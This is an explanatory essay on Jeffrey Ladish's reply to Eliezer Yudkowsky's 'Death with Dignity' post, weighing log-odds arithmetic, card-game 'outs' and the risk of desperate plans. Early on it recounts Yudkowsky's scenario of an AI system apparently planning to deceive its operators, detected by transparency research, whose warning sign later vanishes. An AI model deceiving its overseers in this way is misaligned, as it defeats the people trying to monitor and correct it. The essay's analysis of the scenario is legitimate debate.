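# "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs": Jeffrey Ladish's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky

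## What Ladish was answering: Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is an April 2022 essay about how people should think and act if they expect advanced AI to wipe out humanity. It replies to a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the forum LessWrong on 1 April. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Ladish is a security researcher who went on to run Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangers of AI. For the sake of argument, he accepted both Yudkowsky's terrible odds and the goal of improving them, and objected only to describing the task in terms of "dignity". His reply therefore retains much of Yudkowsky's post, including some arithmetic that readers disputed.

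### Why Yudkowsky despaired, and what he proposed

Yudkowsky thought survival was very unlikely because nobody had a method for building a very capable system that reliably pursues its makers' goals, and he saw none coming. MIRI had looked for one and failed. He thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, had no chance of working in practice. He thought Chris Olah's transparency research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal numbers, might at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system was possibly planning to deceive its operators.

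In his scenario, the warning then reaches the managers, who ask what to do about it. Nobody can tell them, since people can spot a plot without knowing how to build a system that doesn't plot. The evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, so the project goes on, and soon the warning sign disappears. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he expected Facebook's AI lab to cause the same catastrophe a year or so later.

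Others who worry about AI accept parts of this argument but not its conclusion. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* agrees that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what breaks, and that this may fail with AI alignment. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. *Success without dignity* disputes the premise that failure is nearly certain. It argues that a roughly human-level system that was really aligned would change the world so much that almost any outcome would be possible afterwards. Events since then have not settled the disagreement. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one participant judged Christiano's predictions somewhat better than Yudkowsky's so far, though not by much. The examples given there, a bet on the International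 Mathematical Olympiad and the speed of AI takeoff, bear only indirectly on whether humanity survives.

Yudkowsky worried that few people can motivate themselves to work when their effort makes no visible difference to the odds. He pictured the chance of success, plotted against how well the work is going, as a logistic curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at either end. Near 50%, extra effort visibly changes the chance. At the bottom, a heroic project that doubles humanity's prospects takes them, in his words, "from 0% to 0%".

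So Yudkowsky proposed caring about dignity instead. Someone who cannot expect to save the world can still expect to make its failure a little less shameful. Humanity dies with more dignity if the managers heard a serious warning and went ahead for reasons that seemed sensible than if nobody had tried to produce a warning. He joked that anyone who earns humanity one dignity point earns a hundred personally.

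Yudkowsky had a practical argument for this. His model of the situation was bound to be wrong somewhere, and the error might turn out to help. He and his colleagues called a helpful error like this a "miracle", though they meant nothing supernatural. People who had done the work beforehand could take advantage of it, so enough dignity might mean not dying at all. He told readers not to get their hopes up, because when engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner and in a way they didn't foresee, rather than flying straight on half the fuel.

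### How far it was a joke

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fool's Day, and its last question and answer played on the date. An imagined reader asks whether the post is a joke, and Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, or rather that it previews what might need to be said if matters ever got that desperate. A MIRI colleague then posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had read and endorsed. The colleague explained that this final answer was a joke, as was the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, since a gloomy estimate is not a strategy. According to the colleague, the rest stated Yudkowsky's real views, though "0%" loosely meant a very small number.

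The same clarification denied that MIRI had given up or required its researchers to think in these terms. The researchers did not all share that pessimism either. Five of them had answered the colleague's survey a year earlier and put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Yudkowsky had also been using the phrase in earnest for months. Asked in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021 what alignment researchers should work on, he answered that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like trying to die with more dignity. In other conversations from that autumn, he used dignity almost as a grading scale for labs. He said a lab would die with little dignity if it saw its system misbehave on a held-out test and proceeded anyway, and with less if it had never thought to have such a test.

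Yudkowsky included the mock retraction to give readers who might panic an easy way out of believing him. One commenter said that if Yudkowsky really thought things were this bad, he would count the retraction as a lie of the kind the post condemns. Someone replied that a falsehood everyone recognises deceives nobody. That would be a good defence if everyone had recognised the falsehood, but several readers in the thread asked which parts Yudkowsky meant.

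### Odds, log odds and bits

Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is a bit, and a project that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit of dignity.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds in bits |
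|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 : 999 | −9.96 |
| 0.2% | 1 : 499 | −8.96 |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | −6.63 |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 : 1 | +1 |
| 80% | 4 : 1 | +2 |

Going from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%, although the first gain is a tenth of a percentage point and the second is nearly seventeen points. Bits also add up, which is why Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an explainer on probability, recommends them for building intuitions about strength of evidence. Getting from 0.1% to an even chance takes about ten bits, whether they come from one project or from ten.

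There is a reason besides morale to count this way. A commenter imagined that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some unknown threshold *t*. If the quality the field reaches follows a logistic distribution with mean *m* and spread *s*, the log odds of success (in natural logarithms) are (*m* − *t*)/*s*. Work that raises the mean by one unit then adds 1/*s* to the log odds, wherever the threshold lies. On these assumptions, a researcher can tell how much a project contributed without knowing how hard the whole problem is. The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution, which nobody has measured.

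### Two warnings

Yudkowsky spent much of the post on what people do wrong once they believe the odds are this bad. One of his imagined questioners has a clever scheme for saving the world. Critics say it can't work, but if the critics are right then everyone dies anyway, so why not act as if they are wrong? This is planning on a comfortable improbability: adopting an unlikely assumption because the alternative is unpleasant, and then living inside it. (It is easy to confuse with planning around something that any successful plan would need, a distinction that matters a good deal for Ladish's advice.)

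Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They make another with each new piece of bad news, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He wrote that the argument could justify at most one such gamble, and that the people who use it don't keep count. He also thought that plans in untested fields do far worse than expected. A scheme that seemed certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance, and one that seemed 40% likely to work had no chance. He offered no data for either figure. His other objection was that these schemes do damage by drawing people and money away from work that would help in more likely worlds.

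His main reason, though, was that good surprises do happen, but rarely the particular one that somebody has staked everything on. He expected the survivors to be people who kept looking at the real situation, improved their chances where they could, and were ready when a good surprise came. This argument depends on good surprises being spread over many places that nobody can name in advance. If they clustered in two or three identifiable places, betting on one would be a much better idea.

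Replacing the goal of "survive" with "die with dignity" may itself be a comfortable substitution. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short restatement of the post, concedes that this resembles trying to try instead of simply trying, but argues that it harms a person's decisions less than false beliefs do.

The other warning was for people who conclude that ordinary morality no longer applies when the world is ending. Yudkowsky's stock example was robbing a bank to give money to the poor. People who are good at weighing consequences see at once that the robber would get caught, trust would fall, and the cause's reputation would suffer. People who see only the happy poor should, in his view, stop calculating and go by their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He said that if good people lie to keep everyone calm or to raise money, others can't learn anything from what they say,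 so nobody will believe them when an unexpected chance appears and they need to be believed quickly. He also wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," because he expected the next extreme scheme to fail like the others.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that only outcomes count and that a strategy that breaks moral rules is worth adopting if it adds even one chance in a hundred thousand of survival. The reply was that people often misjudge whether effects this small are good or bad. The log-odds measure supports this reply, because for someone who starts at a 0.1% chance of survival, the extra chance is worth about 0.014 bits, and it is hard to believe that anyone can estimate the effects of a drastic act that finely. But the reply only concerns human judgement. Log odds do not rule out an atrocity that would truly add three bits, so the warning depends on Yudkowsky's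 claim that no such options exist in practice.

In one example from the thread, a commenter imagined a third world war as a good thing because the two sides would wreck each other's data centres and chip factories. Someone replied that war would more likely make governments notice AI, spend several trillion dollars on it and race each other to build it first.

### Is log odds the right thing to maximise?

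A commenter pointed out that log odds rank gambles inconsistently. Suppose one policy gives an even chance of ending up in a world with a 0.1% chance of survival or in one with a 1% chance, while another policy gives a sure 0.5%. The gamble's overall chance of survival is 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. But the log odds of its two branches, −9.96 and −6.63, average to −8.30, which corresponds to a sure chance of about 0.32%. The sure 0.5% has log odds of −7.64, so it ranks higher by this measure. The ranking depends on whether one averages the two branches before or after taking the logarithm, which shouldn't matter to a consistent chooser.

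This could make ignorance look valuable. Somebody who believes the chance is 0.55% has log odds of −7.50. If she can find out which of the two worlds she is in, her log odds afterwards will average −8.30. Finding out lowers her dignity by 0.8 bits on average, even though it doesn't affect anyone's survival and might help her plan. This happens because log odds are concave below 50%, so spreading out the probabilities lowers the average. (The comment calls the logarithm convex, but it is concave.) Above 50%, log odds are convex, and the same rule starts to favour gambles that lower the chance of survival.

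As the objector acknowledged, this problem doesn't arise if one calculates the total chance of survival under each policy before converting it to log odds, because the policy with the higher chance also has the higher log odds. In that case, Ladish's stated goal, "maximise the log odds", means the same as "maximise the chance". Another commenter noted that a unit of measurement need not be the thing one values. For example, people count their wealth in dollars without caring equally about each dollar.

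A reply in the thread explained why someone whose long-term goal is to raise the probability of survival might maximise bits for a while instead. Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling your money and a 49% chance of losing it all. Its average return is positive, but a gambler who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has about one chance in 840 of ending with anything. Someone who expects many more bets does better to stake a fraction each time, which amounts to maximising the logarithm of wealth. Similarly, log odds are a good short-term guide to survival when there will be plenty of later chances to add bits, no later chance to gain a large amount of probability at once, and enough time to get past the point where each bit barely raises the probability.

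The objector answered this too, saying that if you expect to gain bits later, you should count them in your estimate today. Somebody at 0.1% who is confident of eight more bits should already be at about 20%. Yudkowsky's post avoids this inconsistency because he expected a few projects to add bits and a run of bad news to take them away again, but that expectation also removes most of the hope.

A different defence came from a commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, who disliked most of the post's wording and disagreed with most of its factual claims. A reply calls him Paul, and his stated 20% risk of doom is close to the 22% for AI takeover in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. He wrote that a great success on some central research problem might cut his estimate of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In percentages, they seem to disagree wildly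 about how much the success helped, but the gains are similar in bits. His odds of survival move from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain of 1.2 bits, and Yudkowsky's move from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of 1.0. Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Two people who learn the first digit can agree that they have gained 3.3 bits, even if one thinks two dials remain and the other thinks nine.

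This is the best argument for the measure, but it holds only if the two first agree that the digit is right. Yudkowsky gave Christiano's own schemes no chance of working, which comes to roughly zero bits, and no choice of units will settle that disagreement. Measuring in bits also doesn't determine how hard anyone should work. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he put the chance of survival near 50% and each bit added many percentage points, but by April 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

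## Ladish's argument: the same strategy under a better description

Ladish found three claims in Yudkowsky's post: that humanity is very likely doomed, that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to adopt the mindset of dying with dignity. He granted the first two for the sake of argument and rejected the third.

The remaining disagreement is narrow and mostly about psychology. If everyone agrees on the goal, a mindset should be judged by how it affects how hard people work and which projects they choose. Ladish expected "dying with dignity" to make him less useful because he found it demotivating and depressing. He acknowledged that minds differ and told readers who liked Yudkowsky's version to keep it, but he thought another description would suit more people.

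### The card game behind the phrase

The other description came out of a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix about Yudkowsky's post. Rose brought up Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which two players draw creatures and spells from their decks and try to reduce each other's life total to zero. Limiting the damage and taking small gains almost always fails for a player who is far enough behind, though it is tempting. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, or which cards the opponent might fail to draw, and to plan for one of those events even if it is unlikely. Magic players call such a card or event an "out", and planning around it "playing to your outs".

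Suppose a player has 30 cards left in her deck and her opponent has seven life. Three of her cards can hurt the opponent directly: two deal three damage each and one deals seven. If she attacks with all her creatures now, she brings the opponent down to three life but leaves herself undefended, so she gets only one more draw before she loses. Any of the three cards would win, so her chance is 3/30, or 10%. If she uses up her creatures in defence instead, she survives long enough to draw two cards. But the opponent still has seven life, so only the seven-damage card can win, and her chance of drawing it is 2/30, or 6.7%.

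Attacking is the better play, though it looks reckless because nine times out of ten it only makes her lose one turn sooner. Her odds of winning are 1:9 if she attacks and 1:14 if she defends, a difference of about 0.64 bits, so a player who counted in Yudkowsky's units would attack too. The better play depends on how many outs defending spoils. If two of the three cards could still win after she defends, two draws would give her a 13% chance, and if all three could, 19%, so she should defend in either case.

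Something close to this happened in a semi-final of the 2006 Pro Tour in Honolulu. Craig Jones had six life left, his opponent Olivier Ruel had seven, and Jones held a single card, Char, which deals four damage to a target and two to the player who casts it. The obvious play was to kill Ruel's best creature, and one of the commentators wanted him to do it. Jones instead let Ruel's attack through, dropping to three life, and cast Char on Ruel. That left Jones on one life and Ruel on three. Jones then drew Lightning Helix, which deals three damage, enough to win.

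In *Playing From Behind*, Jim Davis estimates that Jones would have lost more than 90% of the time, but argues that he was still right. Jones was much more likely to draw one particular card than to win by killing the creature, though killing it felt more like normal Magic. After killing it, he would have needed at least one more damage spell to stay alive, then a creature of his own to win, while Ruel drew nothing useful for turn after turn.

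*Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), an article from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, gives the general argument for playing this way. The player loses however she played if the out doesn't come, and preparing for it makes her more likely to win if it does. She therefore gives up nothing by assuming it will come. This holds only if ordinary play is certain to lose. In the 30-card example, defending wins 6.7% of the time. Attacking means giving up that chance, so she has to compare it with her chance of winning by attacking. Davis likewise tells players to prefer the safer play unless they are too far behind for it to work.

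### Why change the words if the strategy is the same?

Ladish thought he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same actions. "I think the strategy is identical", he wrote. Both wanted people to raise the log odds of survival and to be ready if something unexpected helped. In his post, Yudkowsky had asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, and had answered, "Don't be ridiculous." Ladish objected that the phrase suggests surrender even though Yudkowsky didn't intend it to.

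When Ladish searched Google for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. The phrase made him picture someone peaceful who has stopped fighting to survive, whereas a Magic player looking for outs seemed to him careful and engaged. His version also changes the activity from "dying" to "playing" and the goal from "dignity" to "outs".

One commenter on Ladish's post instead thought Yudkowsky meant the dignity of a soldier who keeps fighting to the end. A reader made the same comparison under *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, which gives the same argument as the 80-second restatement. That reader wrote that soldiers facing awful odds don't tell themselves a miracle will save them, but resolve to fight until their last breath. The first commenter still thought "die with dignity" was a bad slogan, because its link to assisted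 dying is too strong to be worth contesting, and suggested "die fighting with dignity" as a slight improvement. Another reader objected that any phrase beginning with "dying" sounds as if one has given up and is only going through the motions.

Ladish also wanted to keep hope, which Yudkowsky had told readers not to invest in. He enjoyed thinking about a glorious transhumanist future, in which technology has freed people from limits such as ageing, and the thought helped him get up in the morning. He wrote that he had detached his "grimometer" because it wasn't helping him. The word echoes Nate Soares's essay *Detach the grim-o-meter*. The idea is that a person's mood need not follow their estimate of how bad things are.

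Ladish thought Yudkowsky distrusted hope because people who need to believe in a way out stop seeing the facts. He shared the worry but didn't think it required talk of death. A Magic player can know she will probably lose and still look for outs until the game is over.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* lists three options for people who despair of success. They can change their psychology, so that long odds no longer paralyse them. They can change their beliefs by persuading themselves that the odds are better, which the summary calls hope. Or they can change their goal from survival to dignity, as Yudkowsky proposed. Ladish used the word "hope", but he wanted to keep his beliefs about the odds and change how he felt about them. That is a change in psychology, which the summary describes as the ideal option but, going by the historical record, a really hard one.

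*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) raises the same difficulty. Its author doubts that many people can give a project very low odds and still feel motivated by it, and suggests that those who seem to manage this may have quietly adopted a new goal, playing to their outs as well as possible. They can achieve that goal whether or not humanity survives, so it amounts to dignity points under another name. The author doesn't object to this, and Ladish need not either, since he had said the strategies were the same. But it would mean that Ladish's version motivates people the same way Yudkowsky's does, by giving them a goal they can reach.

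One commenter suggested that playing to outs might also avoid the inconsistent rankings that log odds can produce, but Ladish had accepted log odds as the measure.

### What to do when there are no known outs

A Magic player knows what is in her deck, but Ladish pointed out that the world is much more complicated than a card game, so nobody can sit and wait for a particular card. Playing to outs might therefore mean spending most of one's time looking for them. His examples were searching for alignment strategies that might work, finding extremely talented people who could do good research, and searching for ways to govern AI that would buy time and make the race between developers less intense. He told readers they had to identify a real potential out before they could play to it.

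Ladish wrote in the comments that he didn't currently know of any outs. He thought he knew some things an out might require and was working on those, while occasionally trying to find an out himself. He hoped somebody would come up with a good one.

Ladish's answer to not seeing a way to win was to find out more. A Magic player can hardly do that in the middle of a game, since she can't stop to design a new card. Wizards of the Coast instead recommends making the game more complicated, for instance by taking some extra damage to keep more creatures on the table, because a messy position gives both players more chances to be surprised. Ladish did not carry that advice over to AI.

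When no outs are known, a typical day's work looks much the same under either description. Recruiting researchers or studying governance, for example, is also what Yudkowsky would call earning dignity. This supports Ladish's claim that the two strategies are identical, at least as he and Yudkowsky understood them.

The phrases might still lead other people to different projects. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom*, the author worries, without much confidence, that "playing to your outs" pushes people to devise a complete plan from the present to success, even if it is unlikely to work. A Magic player who reviewed the essay gave the example of counting on a 10% chance and then a separate 30% chance, or 3% overall. The author guesses that robust plans of that length are too hard to make, and says more projects should simply leave the world better placed, for example by helping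 people understand what happens inside neural networks, or at least by talking to governments.

Ladish's own examples are partial contributions of this kind, so the criticism doesn't apply to how he uses the metaphor. But he judged Yudkowsky's phrase by what it ordinarily suggests, not by what Yudkowsky meant, and by that standard the criticism is fair. An out in a card game wins the game, so someone who takes the comparison literally may skip useful work because it wouldn't win by itself.

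A commenter on Ladish's post made a related argument for keeping the word "dignity". I think it is the most serious one in the thread because it doesn't depend on anyone's mood. If someone has to choose between two plans, and each on its own seems to leave the chance of survival at about zero, they may be able to sense which plan is more dignified even when they can't tell which makes survival more likely. The commenter compared this to tidying a codebase when nobody knows where the bugs are. The programmer can see that the code is cleaner, and cleaner code is generally easier to repair, even if she can't say which bug her tidying will help to fix.

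The commenter agreed that Ladish's approach would make a lot of sense if people had real outs and knew how to play to them. They therefore disagree about whether a sense of dignity is a better guide to survival than a direct guess. Yudkowsky defined dignity as log odds of survival, but an action that feels dignified may not raise those odds. A brave public statement might feel very dignified and change nothing, while a dull job in computer security might help. Programmers find out later whether tidying their code made bugs easier to fix, but nobody has been able to compare several civilisations that built advanced AI to see which dignified efforts mattered.

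### Does the wording change how people work?

In a comment, Ladish wrote that he was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, and somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" was really useful for him and people like him. He was not very confident that it was a good replacement in general, because he didn't know how many people would respond as he did.

His main evidence about anyone else came from the day before, when a leading alignment researcher told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail had damaged their own motivation. Ladish concluded that the effect was real, though he didn't know how large it was. He thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones.

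The conversation is good evidence that pessimism can discourage a capable person, but it is little help in choosing between the two phrases. Hearing that the plans wouldn't work discouraged the researcher. Ladish wanted Yudkowsky to keep finding flaws in people's plans, which he called very important, and a researcher who hears that a plan is hopeless may be just as discouraged if the critic then talks about outs.

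A commenter on *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* recommended that everyone try the dignity mindset for an hour or two, reasoning that people who find it harmful won't use it. The researcher's experience counts against this reasoning, because they hadn't chosen to try a mindset. They had been listening to a prominent person in their field, which is harder to opt out of.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post had already reacted in different ways. One said that taking "help humanity die with dignity" as a goal would amount to giving up, and that he wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it. Another felt more motivated by the thought that they and their family would die soon, enough to consider leaving a well-paid job to work on the problem. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom* reported that the dignity framing basically worked. When the author's wife had cancer, which she survived, the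 author did many things to avoid regretting later, if she died, that something that might have helped had gone untried. The author wasn't sure whether this counted as a point for Yudkowsky, but it at least shows how a person can work hard for someone's survival while thinking about how they will feel if the effort fails.

Some people may need both descriptions at different times. A commenter on Ladish's post had found a period of mourning and acceptance important, mostly in October 2017, but didn't think mourning was the right mood for hour-by-hour tasks. Yudkowsky wanted readers to face a grim reality so that they would be less tempted to break ethical rules or quietly assume good news, and the commenter doubted that announcing a "play to your outs" strategy could have achieved this. Once readers had absorbed that lesson, the commenter expected many of them, though not all, to work better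 day to day with Ladish's phrase in mind.

If that is right, it is hard to compare the phrases by asking people which one helps, because Ladish and his readers had all seen Yudkowsky's version first. Some of them may have found "playing to your outs" useful because they had already mourned. A newcomer who heard only that phrase might take it as permission to be optimistic.

Another commenter thought people should come to terms with the danger early. If Yudkowsky's model is right, many of the good outcomes depend on a surprising piece of luck close to the end, and people will have to act on it quickly. Those who have already accepted the danger should be steadier then than those who are panicking for the first time. The commenter, who admitted to knowing basically nothing about psychology, thought it a bad sign if people turned to a more comfortable description while the danger was still easy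 to ignore. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that people who accept the danger early will still be working on the problem when the crisis arrives. Ladish worried that some of them would have lost heart by then.

Someone else wondered whether there was "some subtle denial" in Ladish's phrase, as if he were resisting an emotional adjustment he still had to make. His factual statements give little support for this. He accepted terrible odds for the sake of argument and admitted that he knew of no outs, which a person in denial would find hard to do. But the question was about his feelings, and he had said that he kept those separate from his estimate of the odds. An outsider could see that as denial or as a sensible way to keep working. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described nearly the opposite experience. No longer having to believe that things would work out felt like noticing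 the ground under one's feet, and it made life more joyful and creative.

According to an article from Wizards of the Coast, most card players play their best in close games and their worst in lopsided ones, because they lose hope when they are far behind. That fits Yudkowsky's fear that people stop trying when effort makes no visible difference. The article encourages players by saying that they will benefit from learning to save one hopeless game in a hundred. But that benefit comes from playing hundreds of games. A player who makes the right move and loses can expect the habit to help in some later tournament, but humanity gets no later tournament. Ladish's player has to care about a single unlikely win for its own sake, which is harder to keep up than good habits at cards.

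All the evidence on motivation is personal testimony, mostly from people who had read one or both posts and felt strongly enough to comment. It shows that the phrases affect people differently and that at least a few find Yudkowsky's discouraging, but it can't show which phrase would help more people, or whether those who feel more motivated go on to do more useful work. One commenter suspected that readers welcomed "playing to your outs" mainly because it was less depressing than the alternative, and worried that it gave people the illusion of having a strategy without directing their attention anywhere useful.

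## Which long shots the advice allows

Ladish admitted that "play to your outs" could lead people into the planning errors that Yudkowsky had warned about. He told readers who have no outs not to take whatever plan comes closest and try to make it work. But he thought people could reasonably work on something that will probably fail, provided that humanity can't survive without it.

### Comfortable improbabilities and necessary parts

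Ladish thought any successful plan would probably need several things to go right. A person may start working on one of them even if she doubts that the others will happen in time. He contrasted this with planning on one of Yudkowsky's comfortable improbabilities.

Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance, and her plans may be useless or harmful in the other 99.2%. Suppose instead that survival needs four independent things, one with a 10% chance and the others with 30% each, so the chance of getting all four is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.27%. A researcher who raises the first from 10% to 20% raises the total to 0.54%. She has doubled humanity's chances, a gain of about one bit, without assuming that anything will go well.

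Her work doubles the total as long as none of the other three figures is zero, so she doesn't need to be optimistic about them. If she assumed they would all succeed, she would put her gain at ten percentage points instead of 0.27, which is 37 times the real figure. But she must avoid weakening the other parts. If her project attracts so many people that one of the 30% parts falls to 15%, the total returns to 0.27%.

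If humanity can't survive without some event, planning for that event neglects no future in which humanity survives. But planning on a comfortable improbability neglects the futures in which the assumption is false and humanity survives anyway. Yudkowsky thought these made up most of the surviving futures.

Ladish gave no method for telling whether a part is necessary. It is easy to get this wrong, because people also say "if this is false, we're all dead anyway" to defend unlikely assumptions they find comforting. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*, a post from about a year later, discusses an example. It says that, given how fast AI was advancing, people might understandably start acting as if alignment were easy, on the grounds that humanity is doomed if it is hard. The post calls this playing one's outs and argues that it is a mistake.

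The post compares the hard and easy cases of alignment by multiplying the chance of each by the value people can still secure in it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is hard. A researcher working on the hard problem would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival if alignment is hard, and one working on the easy problem would add 0.5 points if it is easy. Overall, the first project adds 0.09 points and the second adds 0.05. Survival depends on alignment being easy only if the hard version is completely hopeless, and Ladish had a plan for the hard version that seemed workable.

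A solution that works if the problem is hard would probably also work if the problem turned out to be easier. For the same reason, cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though nobody eavesdrops on most messages.

*continue working on hard alignment don't give up* uses "playing their outs" as the name for the error Ladish was trying to exclude. One commenter wanted Ladish to see the post, because this use of the phrase was exactly why the commenter had opposed it a year earlier. A single post can't show how often people misread Ladish. Another commenter thought the evidence favoured easy alignment, so the idea of outs didn't apply. Someone who believes this because of the evidence isn't making a comfortable assumption, even if she is wrong.

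It is easier to show that a vague goal is necessary than a specific one. Under Ladish's post, someone suggested setting powerful AI aside for a while and learning to back up human minds. A reply pointed out that somebody else could still build a powerful AI that would take the backups apart for resources, so people have to prevent the creation of AI that grabs resources. That goal is very likely necessary, but it doesn't tell a researcher what to work on. Finding a way to detect deception inside a neural network is a more specific goal, but humanity might survive without it, for instance if governments stopped the most dangerous projects first. In practice, people can look for goals that many routes to survival would need, and check that working on them doesn't close off the other routes.

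### Outs that nobody has noticed

Joe Collman, a commenter on Ladish's post, objected that nobody can list the outs for the future of AI the way a Magic player can list the cards left in her deck. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people know about may be a small fraction of those that exist. Someone who plays for a known out will feel that she is following the advice, though she may be ruining others she never noticed. Collman thought the phrase needed prominent warnings about this, and recommended that anyone who adopted it imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" at them until they had thoroughly absorbed it.

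Extending the earlier card example shows how much this can matter. The player attacked with everything because that gave her a 10% chance of winning, while defending gave her 6.7%. That calculation assumed that her opponent could kill her after her second draw. Suppose instead that he needs a particular card to do it, that there is a 30% chance he lacks it, and that if he lacks it she wins half the time by defending. Defending now wins 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 6.7% of the time, or about 20%. Attacking still wins only 10%, because it leaves her undefended and he can kill her with the creatures he already has. If she considered only the outs in her own deck, she would attack and halve her chance of winning.

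Defending is the better play once the chance that her opponent lacks the card is above about 8%. Ladish's description of the strategy covers this case, since it includes cards the opponent might fail to draw. But a player can count the cards in her own deck and has to guess what her opponent is holding, so she can easily leave his bad luck out of the calculation.

Another commenter argued similarly that if one of your outs is that the next few turns won't be as devastating as you expect, almost any way of playing to your outs will be worse than making generally good moves. This commenter thought people should learn more about the state of the game until they were extremely sure they knew all their outs, which in real life means hardly ever playing to them. In that case, the commenter said, Ladish should drop the phrase "play to your outs".

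Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but he didn't think it was a different challenge from increasing dignity. He wrote that people without "a map to victory" will probably lose, and he expected that in most of the worlds where humanity wins, some people will have figured out some outs and played to them. That may well be true, but people could also have played to outs in many of the worlds where humanity loses. Ladish gives a good reason to think that somebody will eventually have to commit to a plan, but Collman could accept that and still want people to search much harder for alternatives first.

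Another commenter worried less about overlooked outs. They argued that if Yudkowsky is right, there are currently no outs, so the main danger is that people mistake bad plans for good ones. Ladish called this a real problem, but still worried about discouraging people from planning at all. Collman conceded that the phrase might suit many people, as long as they were very clear that they didn't know the outs.

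### Desperate plans

Collman's example of a risky out was buying more time to solve alignment. Bad ways of doing this are easy to imagine, some with enormous side effects, and a few would look rational to someone who assumed there was no other way to save the future. A person can make that assumption without stating it, just by forgetting to ask whether anyone else has a better idea or might have one later.

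In a short answer at the end of his post, Ladish wrote that most crazy or violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work", for the reasons Yudkowsky had given. He added that playing to your outs does not justify carrying out bad plans.

A commenter on Ladish's post found this insufficient, because it is much easier to do huge damage on purpose than to solve alignment. The advice therefore does more good than harm only if it leads many more people to look for good plans than to conclude that dangerous ones are necessary. If one misled reader does as much harm as 500 others do good, the advice becomes harmful on balance once it misleads more than about one reader in 500. The commenter expected the post to have a good effect on a large majority of readers, but feared that a few exceptions could outweigh them.

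Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern, but he took some comfort in the fact that people inclined to rash, destructive plans tend to be pretty bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A more competent group could have killed far more people, but Aum still killed more than a dozen and injured thousands. A bungled attack in the name of AI safety could also discredit everyone else working on the problem, a kind of damage Yudkowsky had counted among the consequences people overlook.

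In another exchange, Ladish agreed that "dying with dignity" was the better phrase for warning people against unethical acts, and said he might emphasise that warning more in his own post if he had time. But it frustrated him a little that readers expected it. He compared it to writing about standing up to bullies and having to add that you shouldn't murder them. He wished people didn't need such caveats, but recognised that some might jump to violent plans without realising how likely those were to backfire.

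The comparison with bullies leaves out the main reason for the warning. Ladish's readers, unlike a bully's victim, had just heard something close to a claim that everyone on Earth will die if they fail. That kind of belief can make an extreme act look proportionate.

Yudkowsky's phrase didn't prevent such ideas either. His post argued against desperate schemes at length, yet one reader responded that a cornered rat should always fight, and the discussion soon included a proposal to pair researchers so that one controlled an electrode in the other's pleasure centres, with free access to methamphetamine and LSD. Some people will evidently ignore a careful warning whatever phrase comes with it. One commenter on Ladish's post advised people not to get too clever. The commenter thought psychological warfare against OpenAI would backfire on whoever ran it, and told people to promote alignment research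 or volunteer on an existing project instead.

### What a small chance is worth

Even the best available plan may not be worth carrying out. A commenter on Ladish's post imagined a drastic or expensive step that might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chance of surviving AI by 2%, but may not be worth it if the improvement were only 0.02%. A person whose only goal is to win if possible will take the step in either case, as long as it is her best out. That makes sense in many games, where any win is better than any loss, but in life people also care about what happens on the way to winning.

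This complaint differs from Collman's because it applies even to someone who knows all her outs and has picked the best one. The commenter thought Ladish's answer about violence missed the point, because even if most violent plans are bad, the plans most likely to succeed could still be violent when every plan's chance is very low. Ladish did not reply.

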